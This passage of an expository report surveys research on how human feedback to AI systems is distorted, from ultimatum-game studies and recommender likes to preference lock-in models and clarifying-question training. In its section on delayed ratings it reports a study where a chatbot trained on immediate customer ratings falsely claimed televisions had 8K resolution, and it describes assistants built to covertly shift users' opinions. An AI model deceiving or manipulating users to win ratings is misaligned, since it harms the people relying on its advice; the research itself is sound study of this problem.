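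*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five studies using the same game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People again changed their behaviour whether or not they could benefit. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes much the same result in a version where participants believed that nobody in the study would meet the AI they trained.

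The researchers later invited people to play again and told them their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before continued to behave differently. A developer who announces that training is over therefore can't be sure that people will return to their ordinary choices.

### Are they really teaching?

People who were deliberately teaching an AI would have had no reason to continue once the training stopped. The researchers did not ask participants about their motives, and Kool told WashU that the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, so that participants "could just be taking the easy way out."

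In three experiments in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) told participants that the AI would learn to respond to offers instead of making them. Participants or other people would later propose splits to it. Accepting a low offer now had two benefits, because participants got the money and also taught the AI to accept low offers in future. Those training the AI still rejected unfair offers. The researchers conclude that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train an AI.

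This conclusion assumes that anyone who thought it through would try to make as much money as possible. But someone could think carefully and decide that an AI shouldn't learn to accept bad deals. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people weren't calculating their own gain than that they acted without thinking.

Knowing about the training may not be enough to change behaviour. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) let participants choose whether to train an AI and whether to read how it would use their data. Most agreed to train it without reading, and then behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read the notice rejected more unfair offers, and a detailed notice had about the same effect as a brief one. Because people chose whether to read, those who did may already have cared more about fairness.

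If chatbot users are similar, most of those who agree to the use of their data will behave as if nobody were learning from them, while a minority will try to teach. Both groups' ratings would go into the same dataset, with no label showing who was trying to teach. The intent to teach would then be hidden context, like the instructions given to raters in the dataset that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness.

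### Playing against an AI

Knowing that a machine is learning is different from knowing that the other player is a machine. In the first two experiments by Treiman and colleagues, people responded no differently to offers from an AI than from a person. Most earlier studies found that people accept unfair offers more often from computers than from people, but those studies often presented the human partner more vividly, for example by seating an actor across the table.

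In other games, people treat an AI worse than a person. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five games in which ChatGPT sometimes made the other player's decisions. The other player was still a real person who received the winnings. In one game, 74% of people trusted the other player when that person made the decisions, but only 62% did when ChatGPT made them. Cooperation also fell from 56% to 49% in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if neither betrays than if both do.

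People also offered less in the ultimatum game when ChatGPT, rather than a person, would respond. As responders, the lowest offer they would accept was slightly higher from ChatGPT than from a person, at 4.17 on average compared with 4.12. When they couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or the person was deciding, they behaved much as they did with people, even though they expected others to hand over decisions to ChatGPT.

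The reaction also varies between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 participants in Japan with 604 from an earlier study in the United States. In the trust game, the first player can either end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player. The second player then either shares, which gives both players 70 points, or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. The table shows how many second players chose to share.

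| Country | First player was a human | First player was an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 66% | 56% |
| United States | 75% | 34% |

These players already knew that the first player had trusted them, so doubts about the AI's intentions can't explain the American drop. The smaller Japanese drop was not statistically significant, but the groups were small, so the study could have missed a real difference. In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated about 41% to 42% of the time with either kind of partner, while Americans cooperated 49% of the time with humans and 36% with an AI. People who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States, on a scale from 0 to 6.

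In the trust game, Japanese participants looked much more generous than Americans when playing with an AI, but slightly less generous when playing with a human. A model trained on games with an AI could therefore learn a national difference in generosity that hardly exists when people play with each other. Both samples came from online labour markets, so they may not represent their countries.

The distortion also depends on what people believe the machine is doing. In the data, people may look more selfish than they are with each other if they were only playing against an AI, but stricter about fairness if they thought they were training one.

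### Using likes to steer recommendations

Ratings of songs and videos are closer to the ratings people give chatbots. Clicks on search results reflect both what people wanted and where a result appeared. Likes can also reflect what people hope to see next.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657, who each listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. The researchers told half of them that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave a third no such information. The player chose songs at random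 for everyone, so any differences came from what people believed.

People who thought likes and dislikes mattered most rated 11.7 songs on average, while those who thought listening time mattered most rated 6.4. Those who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't. They also skipped three more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to provide more feedback.

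Some participants may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, but Cen and colleagues argue that this can't explain all the results. First, people who expected recommendations also used the pause, back and fast-forward controls more, although the instructions never mentioned them. Second, people who were told only about listening time gave fewer likes and dislikes than those who got no information. The second argument is weaker, because a cooperative participant might well stop using buttons that seemed unimportant.

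The additional likes may have been honest. Someone who honestly rates twelve songs provides more information than someone who rates six, and the experiment did not measure how much participants enjoyed each song. Their comments suggest that people both provide more information and misrepresent what they enjoy. One participant "hated that Blink 182 song" but gave it a thumbs-up to hear more punk, which was wrong about the song but a useful hint about the genre. Another sometimes withheld a thumbs-up from a song they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones, so the algorithm had no sign that they had enjoyed it.

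The researchers also asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. About 47% clearly described changing their behaviour to influence later recommendations, 28% did not, and 25% gave unclear answers. These figures are rough because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47% is an average with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points between sessions. The question also gave examples of this behaviour, and people answered it just after an experiment that had drawn their attention to how algorithms learn. The question did not measure how often people behave this way.

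If people use ratings to steer a system, a rise in likes can mislead a company comparing two algorithms. Cen and colleagues point out that users might enjoy the new algorithm's suggestions less but click "like" more often to push it towards something else.

Chatbot users may have less reason to do this, because developers pool users' ratings to train one model for everyone. A traveller who clicks a thumbs-down to get better questions may never notice a difference. But the ultimatum games suggest that some people will make a small effort even when only others would benefit.

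### Photographers who stopped sharing

People can also respond by supplying less data. In August 2020, Unsplash, a website where photographers share pictures for others to use, released a set of 25,000 images that companies could use to train AI. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, compared contributors whose pictures were in the set with those whose were not.

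Contributors with pictures in the set left the site at a higher rate than usual, and those who stayed cut their monthly uploads by about 40%. Professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs, and people with several pictures in the set cut back almost twice as much as those with one. The reaction grew about two years later, when capable generative AI became widely known. The researchers could also check Instagram for some contributors, and found no matching drop there. The photographers seem to have been protecting their income against Unsplash's decision rather than giving up photography.

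New uploads from affected contributors were also about 5% less varied and 30% less novel compared with what was already on the site, mostly because the mix of people uploading had changed. The release contained only nature pictures that Unsplash's editors had already selected, so its contributors weren't typical of the site.

Chatbot users rarely make a living from their prompts, so they may not react as strongly. But people might hold back private or sensitive questions if they knew a developer would train on them, and the missing questions could bias the scores, as happened when travellers stopped asking for quiet hotels.

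### When teaching helps

Adapting to a machine can also help it learn. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, describe a robot that already knows walking on the pavement is allowed, and watches a person walk somewhere to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed too.

A literal person only pursues the goal. If grass is allowed, they are equally likely to cross it or take the pavement, and if it isn't, they take the pavement. A pedagogic person always crosses the grass when it is allowed, to show the robot that it is allowed. A literal robot assumes that the person is only pursuing the goal, while a pedagogic robot assumes that the person is teaching.

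The two robots differ when someone takes the pavement. The pedagogic robot concludes that grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have walked on it if it were allowed. If grass is allowed in half of all places, the literal robot puts the chance that it is allowed here at 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one in three.

Each robot's error is the squared difference between the probability it gives that grass is allowed and the truth, which is 1 if grass is allowed and 0 if it is forbidden. Suppose a literal person meets a pedagogic robot. In a quarter of cases, grass is allowed but the person happens to take the pavement, so the robot is certain that grass is forbidden and its error is 1. Its error is 0 in all other cases, so the average is 0.25.

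| Person | Robot | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.17 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.25 |

Results are best when the person is teaching and the robot interprets the person's behaviour as teaching. When it is unclear whether the person is teaching or literal, it is safer for the robot to assume they are literal. Treating a teacher as literal worsens the result by 0.06, compared with 0.25 for treating a literal person as a teacher.

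Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff. Write H0 for the literal person, R0 for the literal robot, H1 for the pedagogic person and R1 for the pedagogic robot. U(H,R) is the payoff they share, so higher is better. The result is:

U(H1,R1) ≥ U(H1,R0) ≥ U(H0,R0) ≥ U(H0,R1)

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. R1 is by definition the best possible response to H1, so no other robot does better with a pedagogic person. Therefore U(H1,R1) ≥ U(H1,R0).
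2. H1 is by definition at least as good as H0 when the robot is literal. Therefore U(H1,R0) ≥ U(H0,R0).
3. R0 is the best possible response to H0, so no other robot does better with a literal person. Therefore U(H0,R0) ≥ U(H0,R1).

People don't have to teach perfectly for this to work, because the second step only requires that the change in their behaviour does not make the shared outcome worse.

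### Real teachers are inconsistent

Milli and Dragan then tested the two assumptions on data from an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues. Sixty people moved across a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three colours was either safe or deducted 2 points, giving eight possible sets of rules. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others knew that another person would learn from their route, and also earned that person's points. These teachers were more likely than the first group to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

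A simulated robot then tried to work out the rules from each route. As the proof predicts, its guesses were significantly worse when it mistook literal people for teachers than when it mistook teachers for literal people. More surprisingly, even with people who were trying to teach, the robot did slightly worse when it assumed they were teaching than when it assumed they were literal, although this difference was not statistically significant.

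One reason is that some people didn't teach in the way the pedagogic model predicts. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were simply earning points, but the pedagogic model better described only 70% of the teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixed group of teachers, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate, so the real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways. These teachers were teaching another person, and people may be less consistent when they teach a machine and have to guess how it learns.

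A more accurate model of how people behave doesn't always help. Milli and Dragan give an abstract example, which can be restated with hotels. Suppose three travellers want a cheap room and six want a quiet one. A third of each group types only "paris hotels", and the rest say what they want. One model has these shares exactly right but wrongly treats the two groups as the same size. When someone types only "paris hotels", it therefore gives cheap and quiet even odds, although quiet is twice as likely.

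A second model has the same error in group size, and also the false assumption that two thirds of those who want quiet leave the word out. It predicts people's messages less accurately, but its two errors happen to cancel out when it estimates what people want. It gives a two in three chance that someone who types "paris hotels" wants quiet, and two of the three people who typed it did.

### When the change doesn't help

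The second step of the proof can fail because people's interests differ from the developer's. Treiman and colleagues recount that in 2016 Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist and sexist messages, leading Microsoft to shut it down within 16 hours. The step can also fail when people mean well but misjudge how the system learns, or when they act out of habit.

Suppose a person always takes the pavement, whether or not grass is allowed. A literal robot that sees them there puts the chance that grass is allowed at one in three, and its average error is 0.28. A robot that expected this habit would learn nothing from the same sight and would stay at one in two. If the person were literal instead, and this robot still took walking on the grass as a sign that grass is allowed, its error would be only 0.19. Here it is safer to assume the habit than to read people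 literally, so Milli and Dragan's ranking no longer holds.

The traveller who types "paris hotels" whatever the trip involves is like the person who always takes the pavement. A chatbot that assumed the traveller was teaching it would conclude that nobody on the trip needs special care, since a good teacher would have mentioned such a need. A chatbot that read the request literally would treat that conclusion as somewhat more likely than before. But if people type the same two words regardless of who is coming, not mentioning the parent is no evidence either way, and the chatbot would do better to ask.

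## Can models and users' preferences reinforce each other?

A chatbot that usually answers "paris hotels" with a list may affect what travellers later ask for and like, and developers then train the next model on those requests and choices. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. Juan Perdomo and colleagues set out this idea in *Performative Prediction* (2020), with the example of a bank that predicts who will default on a loan. If the bank charges risky-looking customers more interest, some will default because of the higher payments, and the bank's next model will rate such customers as even riskier.

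Developers usually retrain a model when the data changes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that the retrained model then changes the data again and soon needs retraining itself. This cycle may end at a stable point, where training on the data a model has influenced produces the same model. But a stable model isn't necessarily a good one. If a chatbot had led everyone to expect lists of hotels, a model that gave only lists would fit the data perfectly.

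The data can shift in this way without anyone's tastes changing, for example when people who want quiet rooms stop asking. The cycle could be stronger if the answers also changed what people want.

### Two rules for a feedback loop

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, describe this second kind of cycle mathematically. In each round, a model generates answers and users pick the ones they like. The developer trains the next model on those picks, and users' preferences then move towards what the new model produces. Two rules govern the changes:

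New share of an answer = (1 − η) × its share of the reference data + η × its share of users' picks

New preferences = (1 − β) × old preferences + β × average features of the new model's answers

Reference data, such as texts that people wrote without the model, come from outside the loop. The parameter η is the fraction of training data that comes from users' choices, and β is the speed at which preferences drift, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way in one round). Features are numbers that describe properties of an answer, such as its topic or tone, and an answer scores higher the better its features match users' preferences. Users choose between two answers by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the scores multiplied by a "sharpness" setting. The higher this setting, the more a small difference in score matters.

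Wei and colleagues prove that without reference data, the model stops changing only when all the answers it still gives have the same score. An answer that starts with a large enough lead, both in the model's output and in users' preferences, eventually replaces all the others, which they call winner lock-in. With enough reference data, the system has only one stable outcome and reaches it from any starting point.

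### Hotel lists against day plans

Suppose a chatbot can answer "paris hotels" with either a list of hotels or a plan for short days. Lists have the features (1, 0) and plans have (0, 1), so a taste for one doesn't affect the score of the other. Users start with a preference of 0.5 for each. They see two answers at a time, choose with a sharpness of 5 and have a drift rate of 0.5. The chatbot initially gives lists 60% of the time.

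Write p for the share of answers that are lists, and s for the chance that a user picks a list over a plan. The share of lists among users' picks is then:

p² + 2p(1 − p)s

The first term covers pairs of two lists, and the second covers pairs with one list and one plan. At first users have no preference, so s is 0.5 and the share of lists stays at 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.60. Users' preferences then move halfway towards the chatbot's 60:40 mix, to 0.55 for lists and 0.45 for plans. Multiplying this gap of 0.1 by the sharpness gives 0.5, which raises s to 0.62. In the next round, the share of lists is 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.62, or about 0.66.

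The table shows this example over five rounds, along with two variations. In the first, evenly split reference data make up 75% of the training data. In the second, there are no reference data and users start with a slight preference for plans (0.525 against 0.475), so they would pick a plan over a list 56% of the time.

| Round | Share of lists, no reference data | Share of lists, 75% reference data | Share of lists, users first prefer plans |
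|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 52.5% | 57% |
| 2 | 66% | 51.0% | 60% |
| 3 | 77% | 50.6% | 67% |
| 4 | 90% | 50.4% | 78% |
| 5 | 98% | 50.3% | 91% |

Lists take over in the first case although nobody preferred them at the start, and in the last case although people slightly preferred plans. If preferences had stayed fixed in the last case, plans would have won, because users would have kept picking them more often. When preferences drift, an answer can win because it was common, even if people initially preferred another.

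Slower drift delays the takeover but doesn't prevent it. In the first case, with a drift rate of 0.1, lists would take six rounds instead of three to pass 75%.

In this example, the even split is the only stable outcome if reference data make up more than about 56% of the training data. With 50% reference data, the share of lists would settle at about 64%. The general proof by Wei and colleagues requires far more reference data. At a sharpness of 5, it guarantees a single outcome only if users' picks make up less than about one ten-billionth of the training data. They note that this condition assumes the worst case and that developers can use more of users' picks in practice.

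Even a single stable outcome may not be what people originally wanted, because it depends on the reference data. If 70% of the reference answers were lists, a mix with 75% reference data would settle at about 75% lists, even though users started out neutral.

### What the experiments tested

Wei and colleagues also trained small models with simulated users. One image generator produced ten kinds of picture for users who at first wanted only aeroplanes. Without reference data, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of its pictures to more than 95% in 20 rounds. With 50% reference data, they settled at around half. With 90%, the mix stayed close to even, whatever the users had first preferred. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, wrote news in four categories for users who preferred sport. Without reference data, sport made up over 90% of its output after ten rounds.

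These experiments mainly tested the effect of users' choices rather than of changes in their tastes. The drift rate was only 0.01, so preferences could move at most 18% of the way towards the model's output in 20 rounds. At a rate of 0.3, aeroplanes came to dominate the model's output more slowly, because the varied pictures in the early rounds weakened the users' one-sided taste.

The experiments show that lock-in can happen in real, imperfectly trained models, but they can't show how fast it would happen with a chatbot, because the researchers chose the drift rate and sharpness themselves. Supporting the theory also requires evidence that people's preferences move towards what a model produces.

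### From chatbots into conversation

People pick up chatbots' words. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues studied 824,634 podcast episodes in an updated version of *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), which includes data up to April 2026. They used software to select unscripted conversations, because ChatGPT might have written parts of a script. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they combined the trends of other words that ChatGPT doesn't favour and whose use had followed a similar path before ChatGPT's release.

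Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above this estimate (95% range 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly.

An experiment with 496 people supports the idea that chatbots can cause such changes. Participants played a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two possible words for an object, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud for a future human player. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 3% noticed the pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary. In older experiments, people may have borrowed a computer's words to help it understand them, but here the chatbot was no longer present. The experiment covered only a few minutes, so the change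 may not have lasted.

A smaller study of podcasts, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), found a similar but uneven change. It compared about 11 million words from before 2022 with 11 million from after it. Twenty words associated with AI became about 23% more common on average, while their synonyms increased by about 3%, which was not statistically significant. But two of the twenty, "crucial" and "realm", became significantly less common. The study compared only two periods, and Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the change.

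"Delve" later became less common again. In the last six months of Yakura and colleagues' data, it was 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 30% below it in business ones. They suggest that people began avoiding the word once it became known as a sign of AI writing. But newer GPT models also use "delve" less than people do, so speakers may still have been following the models. Only the second explanation fits the drift rule. Under either one, a change in the words people use doesn't have to mean a change in what they want.

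### Suggestions that change opinions

Experiments with writing assistants come closer to testing preferences. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to argue for one side.

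People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for the position it was promoting in a given sentence. The opinions they expressed differed by half a standard deviation on average, which is a fairly large effect. Convenience explains part of the effect, since people who wrote quickly followed the assistant more.

Their own opinions shifted less. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The shifts were about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced, even though the researchers had designed the assistant to be strongly one-sided. An ordinary chatbot would probably have a weaker effect in one session, but people might use it every day.

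Knowing about the bias may not protect people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports on two further experiments with 2,582 people by some of the same researchers. In the first, biased suggestions shifted opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than reading a list of the same arguments did. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions changed their opinions. In the second, which measured opinions weeks beforehand, warning people about the bias didn't reduce the effect. Neither experiment tested whether the new opinions lasted.

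An assistant can also influence people without getting them to accept anything they disagree with. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had selected the ideas they saw.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes another experiment, in which people judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their answer 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed, but only 0.3% when it agreed.

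These experiments suggest that people's opinions and judgements can drift somewhat. They don't test whether seeing many hotel lists makes people want lists, which is the most important step in the traveller example. People may defer to an AI about faces because they treat it as an expert, but they have less reason to defer to it about what kind of holiday they would enjoy.

### More alike on the page

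AI suggestions can also make different people's writing more alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English. About half the participants received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

The researchers used a program to measure how similar the texts were in meaning and style. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. The Indian writers moved toward the Americans' usual style more than the Americans moved toward theirs. For emails asking a boss for leave, a program trained to guess the writer's country was right for 83% of those written without suggestions and 60% of those written with them.

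The AI's suggestions may also have changed some of the content. When Indian participants wrote about their favourite food, GPT-4o always suggested pizza or sushi first. None of the 24 who wrote without AI chose sushi, but it appeared in three texts by the 36 who had suggestions. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance.

Much of the extra similarity comes from text that GPT-4o wrote. Accepted suggestions made up about 53% of the Indian texts and 42% of the American ones. Agarwal and colleagues did not test how participants wrote afterwards without the tool, so the result can't show that participants' own style or tastes had changed. But a developer who trained on these texts as examples of human writing could bring GPT-4o's style back into the training data even if people's preferences hadn't changed.

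### Looking for the loop in real conversations

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked for signs of the whole cycle, this time in people's beliefs. In their mathematical model, a user treats an AI's answer as independent evidence, although the AI learned partly from that user. People then count their own beliefs twice, and the AI learns the more confident version. Everyone ends up confident in a false belief if:

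Number of users × users' trust in the AI × the AI's trust in each user > 1

A trust of 0.1 means giving someone's stated belief a tenth of the weight they claim for it. Under the formula, lock-in happens with 100 users once trust is slightly above 0.1 in both directions. Trust in each person may fall as the group grows, so the formula doesn't imply that a chatbot with millions of users must cause lock-in.

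When Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with a small language model, the simulated people's views on several political and social questions converged. In WildChat, a dataset of real ChatGPT conversations, they found that the range of ideas in people's messages dropped suddenly and lastingly after the release of some new GPT versions. They also found some increases, perhaps because people had discovered more uses for the models.

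The drops are consistent with a feedback loop but are weak evidence for one, because new users, new tasks or WildChat's mass-produced prompts could also have caused them. If tastes were drifting, we might also expect a gradual decline rather than a sudden drop at a release.

### When people or models don't follow the rules

Wei and colleagues' drift rule only moves preferences towards the model's output, but people also get bored and seek out something different. Suppose that preferences in the hotel example moved at the same speed towards whichever answer was rarer. The share of lists would stay at 60% at first, then fall to 54%, 49% and 47%, before settling at about 50% without any reference data.

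The theory also assumes a single model, but a traveller tired of lists can try another company's chatbot. Competition could keep day plans available, though it might not help if every company trained on similar data. When models train on one another's outputs, people's choices can sometimes make the models match their preferences less well, according to research cited by Wei and colleagues.

Another simplification is that all users share one set of preferences and see answers from the same mix. Real chatbots respond to what each person asks and tend to copy their users' language more than users copy theirs. If one traveller keeps asking for day plans and another for lists, a chatbot can give each what they want without pushing either towards the average, but it may still reinforce the habits each already has. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation would only replace one large echo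 chamber with many small ones. A traveller who has always typed "paris hotels" could then keep getting lists even if the same chatbot were planning short days for someone else.

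## What can developers do about it?

Clipped wording is the easiest problem to fix, since training on a mix of styles seems to solve most of it. Lost detail, missing requests and lowered standards are harder to fix, and each needs its own remedy.

### Asking before answering

If someone types "paris hotels" without mentioning that a parent is coming, a chatbot can ask who is travelling. But preference training may make it less likely to ask, because raters usually compare single replies, and a reply that only asks a question lists no hotels. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests that this is why chatbots tend to guess, but calls the idea speculation. Some evidence fits it. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) found that preference training made models check less often whether they and the user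 understood each other. Meta's chatbot also asked fewer questions after it was trained on heart reactions.

Zhang, Knox and Choi propose judging a question by the answer it leads to. In the example of the 60 people who wanted a cheap room and the 40 who wanted a quiet one, a list of cheap rooms satisfies the 60 immediately. Asking "Cheap or quiet?" satisfies nobody at first, but it satisfies all 100 once they reply and get the matching list. In their method, simulated users reply to each question and check whether the final answer is the one they wanted. If asking a question and answering directly do equally well, the method favours the direct answer, to discourage needless questions.

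They tested the method on factual questions, many of which had several possible answers. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, which rise when a model gives more of the expected answers and fewer wrong ones.

| What the model learned to do | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always ask, after training on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
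| Always ask, with single-reply ratings of the questions | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always ask, with questions judged by the final answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Decide whether to ask, judged by the final answer | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Judging questions by the final answer worked best, but much of the gain disappeared when the models could decide whether to ask. The scores may also be too high, because GPT-4 played the user and knew the expected answer. The researchers removed replies that gave the answer away, but the remaining ones could still have contained hints.

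Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look further ahead. They simulate how a conversation might continue after each possible reply, and score the whole conversation:

Score = task success − penalty for length + rating for engagement

A reply's reward is its average score over the simulated continuations. In one example, a user wants code that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately gives code that also deletes common words, which the user didn't ask for. Another asks about the details first. A model that rated each reply for helpfulness scored the code higher, but the questions scored higher when the simulation looked two or three turns ahead.

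Wu, Galley and colleagues also had 201 people write documents with an AI assistant. Those who used the model trained this way were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original model, and finished in 10.4% less time. In a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

### When asking goes wrong

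Newer models differ widely in how well they use questions. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave models a point for working out what a simulated user meant and deducted for length and useless questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 84% of the time with an average of 1.4 questions, while K2-Think V2 asked 4.1 and succeeded 74% of the time. When the simulated users gave vague replies, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked almost twice as many questions, but its success rate fell from 71% to 67%. People used to typing two words may also give vague replies.

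The benchmark includes only visibly ambiguous requests. The request "paris hotels" doesn't show that the traveller is a tired parent, so a model could score well and still never ask them the right question.

In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) found that training quickly taught a model when to ask for clarification, but its final answers remained much less accurate than its decisions about asking. Developers can at least reduce unnecessary questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a small model for software tasks, trained to ask only about things that affect the result and that users can answer. It matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions.

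Questions also affect how people judge the answer. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people considered a chatbot's advice on everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or buying a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person saw three answers, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task.

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they spent less time reviewing each of the chatbot's answers (55 seconds, compared with 81 in the other group) and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged (52%, compared with 39%). They were most likely to accept a fault in a part of the plan the chatbot had asked about. For example, someone who wanted to install the lock themselves might get a suitable model that would arrive a week too late.

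The answers given after questions also matched people's preferences better, so Zheng and colleagues can't tell how much of the effect came from being asked. Either way, a developer who trains on satisfaction may reward questions that didn't improve the answer. Multi-turn rewards should therefore depend on whether the answer meets the user's requirements as well as whether the user seems pleased.

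### Finding the people missing from the data

Clarifying questions can't help people who never open the chatbot, so to learn about missing requests, developers could interview people about a task before showing them any system. "What would make this trip a good one?" would work better than "What would you ask a chatbot?", which invites people to leave out whatever they think a machine can't do. Old emails to travel agents could serve the same purpose and also be used as reference data. Interviews are slow, though, and people don't always know what they want until they see some answers.

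Developers can also change how much each user's conversations count. Suppose 10 heavy users have 50 conversations each and want hotel lists, while 90 light users have one conversation each and want day plans. Lists account for 500 of the 590 conversations, or 85%, although only 10% of the people want them. Counting each person equally would correct this, but a developer might give heavy users some extra weight because they have more to gain from improvements.

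People who left are harder to include. Suppose the developer reaches 5 of the 20 people who stopped asking for quiet hotels and counts each one four times. The split between cheap and quiet goes from 60:20 back to 60:40, and the score gap falls from 1.10 to 0.41. This works only if the five are typical of those who left, and the most annoyed people may be the least likely to respond. Because each reply counts four times, one unusual person among the five could also distort the result.

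Nobody seems to have published a test of these methods on chatbot preference data, so it is unclear how much they would help.

### Judging answers later, or against a person's work

A traveller may be happy with a list of hotels until the parent travelling with them is exhausted on the second day. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether delayed ratings give a chatbot better feedback. They trained a shopping chatbot with simulated customers, who couldn't see the products' features and had to rely on its advice. Customers scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that lacked a feature they needed. Otherwise, their score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price they paid, so someone who paid $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scored 0.8.

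Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated customers. When customers rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, training raised their satisfaction but pushed their actual benefit below zero. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When customers learned what they had bought before rating the chatbot, both satisfaction and benefit rose. Liang and colleagues also report better results from the later ratings in a study with real people.

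The outcomes shown to customers can come from an imperfect simulation, because the chatbot's claims don't affect those outcomes. Real outcomes take longer to collect and have many causes, so bad weather could lower a good plan's rating. Delayed ratings mainly correct for expectations that were too high, so a traveller who never expected a chatbot to think about the parent may blame the tiring trip on Paris and still rate the list highly.

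Comparing the answer with a skilled person's work tests the standard more directly. Suppose 70 out of 100 travellers give the list a thumbs-up, but 88 prefer a travel agent's plan when they see both without labels. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the list then scores 2 points lower than the plan, a gap the thumbs-ups alone wouldn't reveal. Expert help is expensive, so developers could probably make this comparison only for a sample of requests. In at least some comparisons, the travel agent should start from the same request as the chatbot. Otherwise, the plan might win only because the travel agent knew about the parent.

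### Teaching people to choose as the algorithm expects

Developers can also try to change how people give feedback. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with a simple delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. In the game, a vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. People watched two short routes and chose the one they preferred.

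An algorithm that learns from these choices has to assume a rule behind them, which might be that people prefer the route with more points so far, or the one with better decisions. Suppose the goal is four moves away. One vehicle makes three moves towards it and has −3 points. Another makes three moves in the opposite direction but picks up two coins, so it has −1. The second vehicle is ahead on points, but the first made better decisions because it is one move from the 50-point goal.

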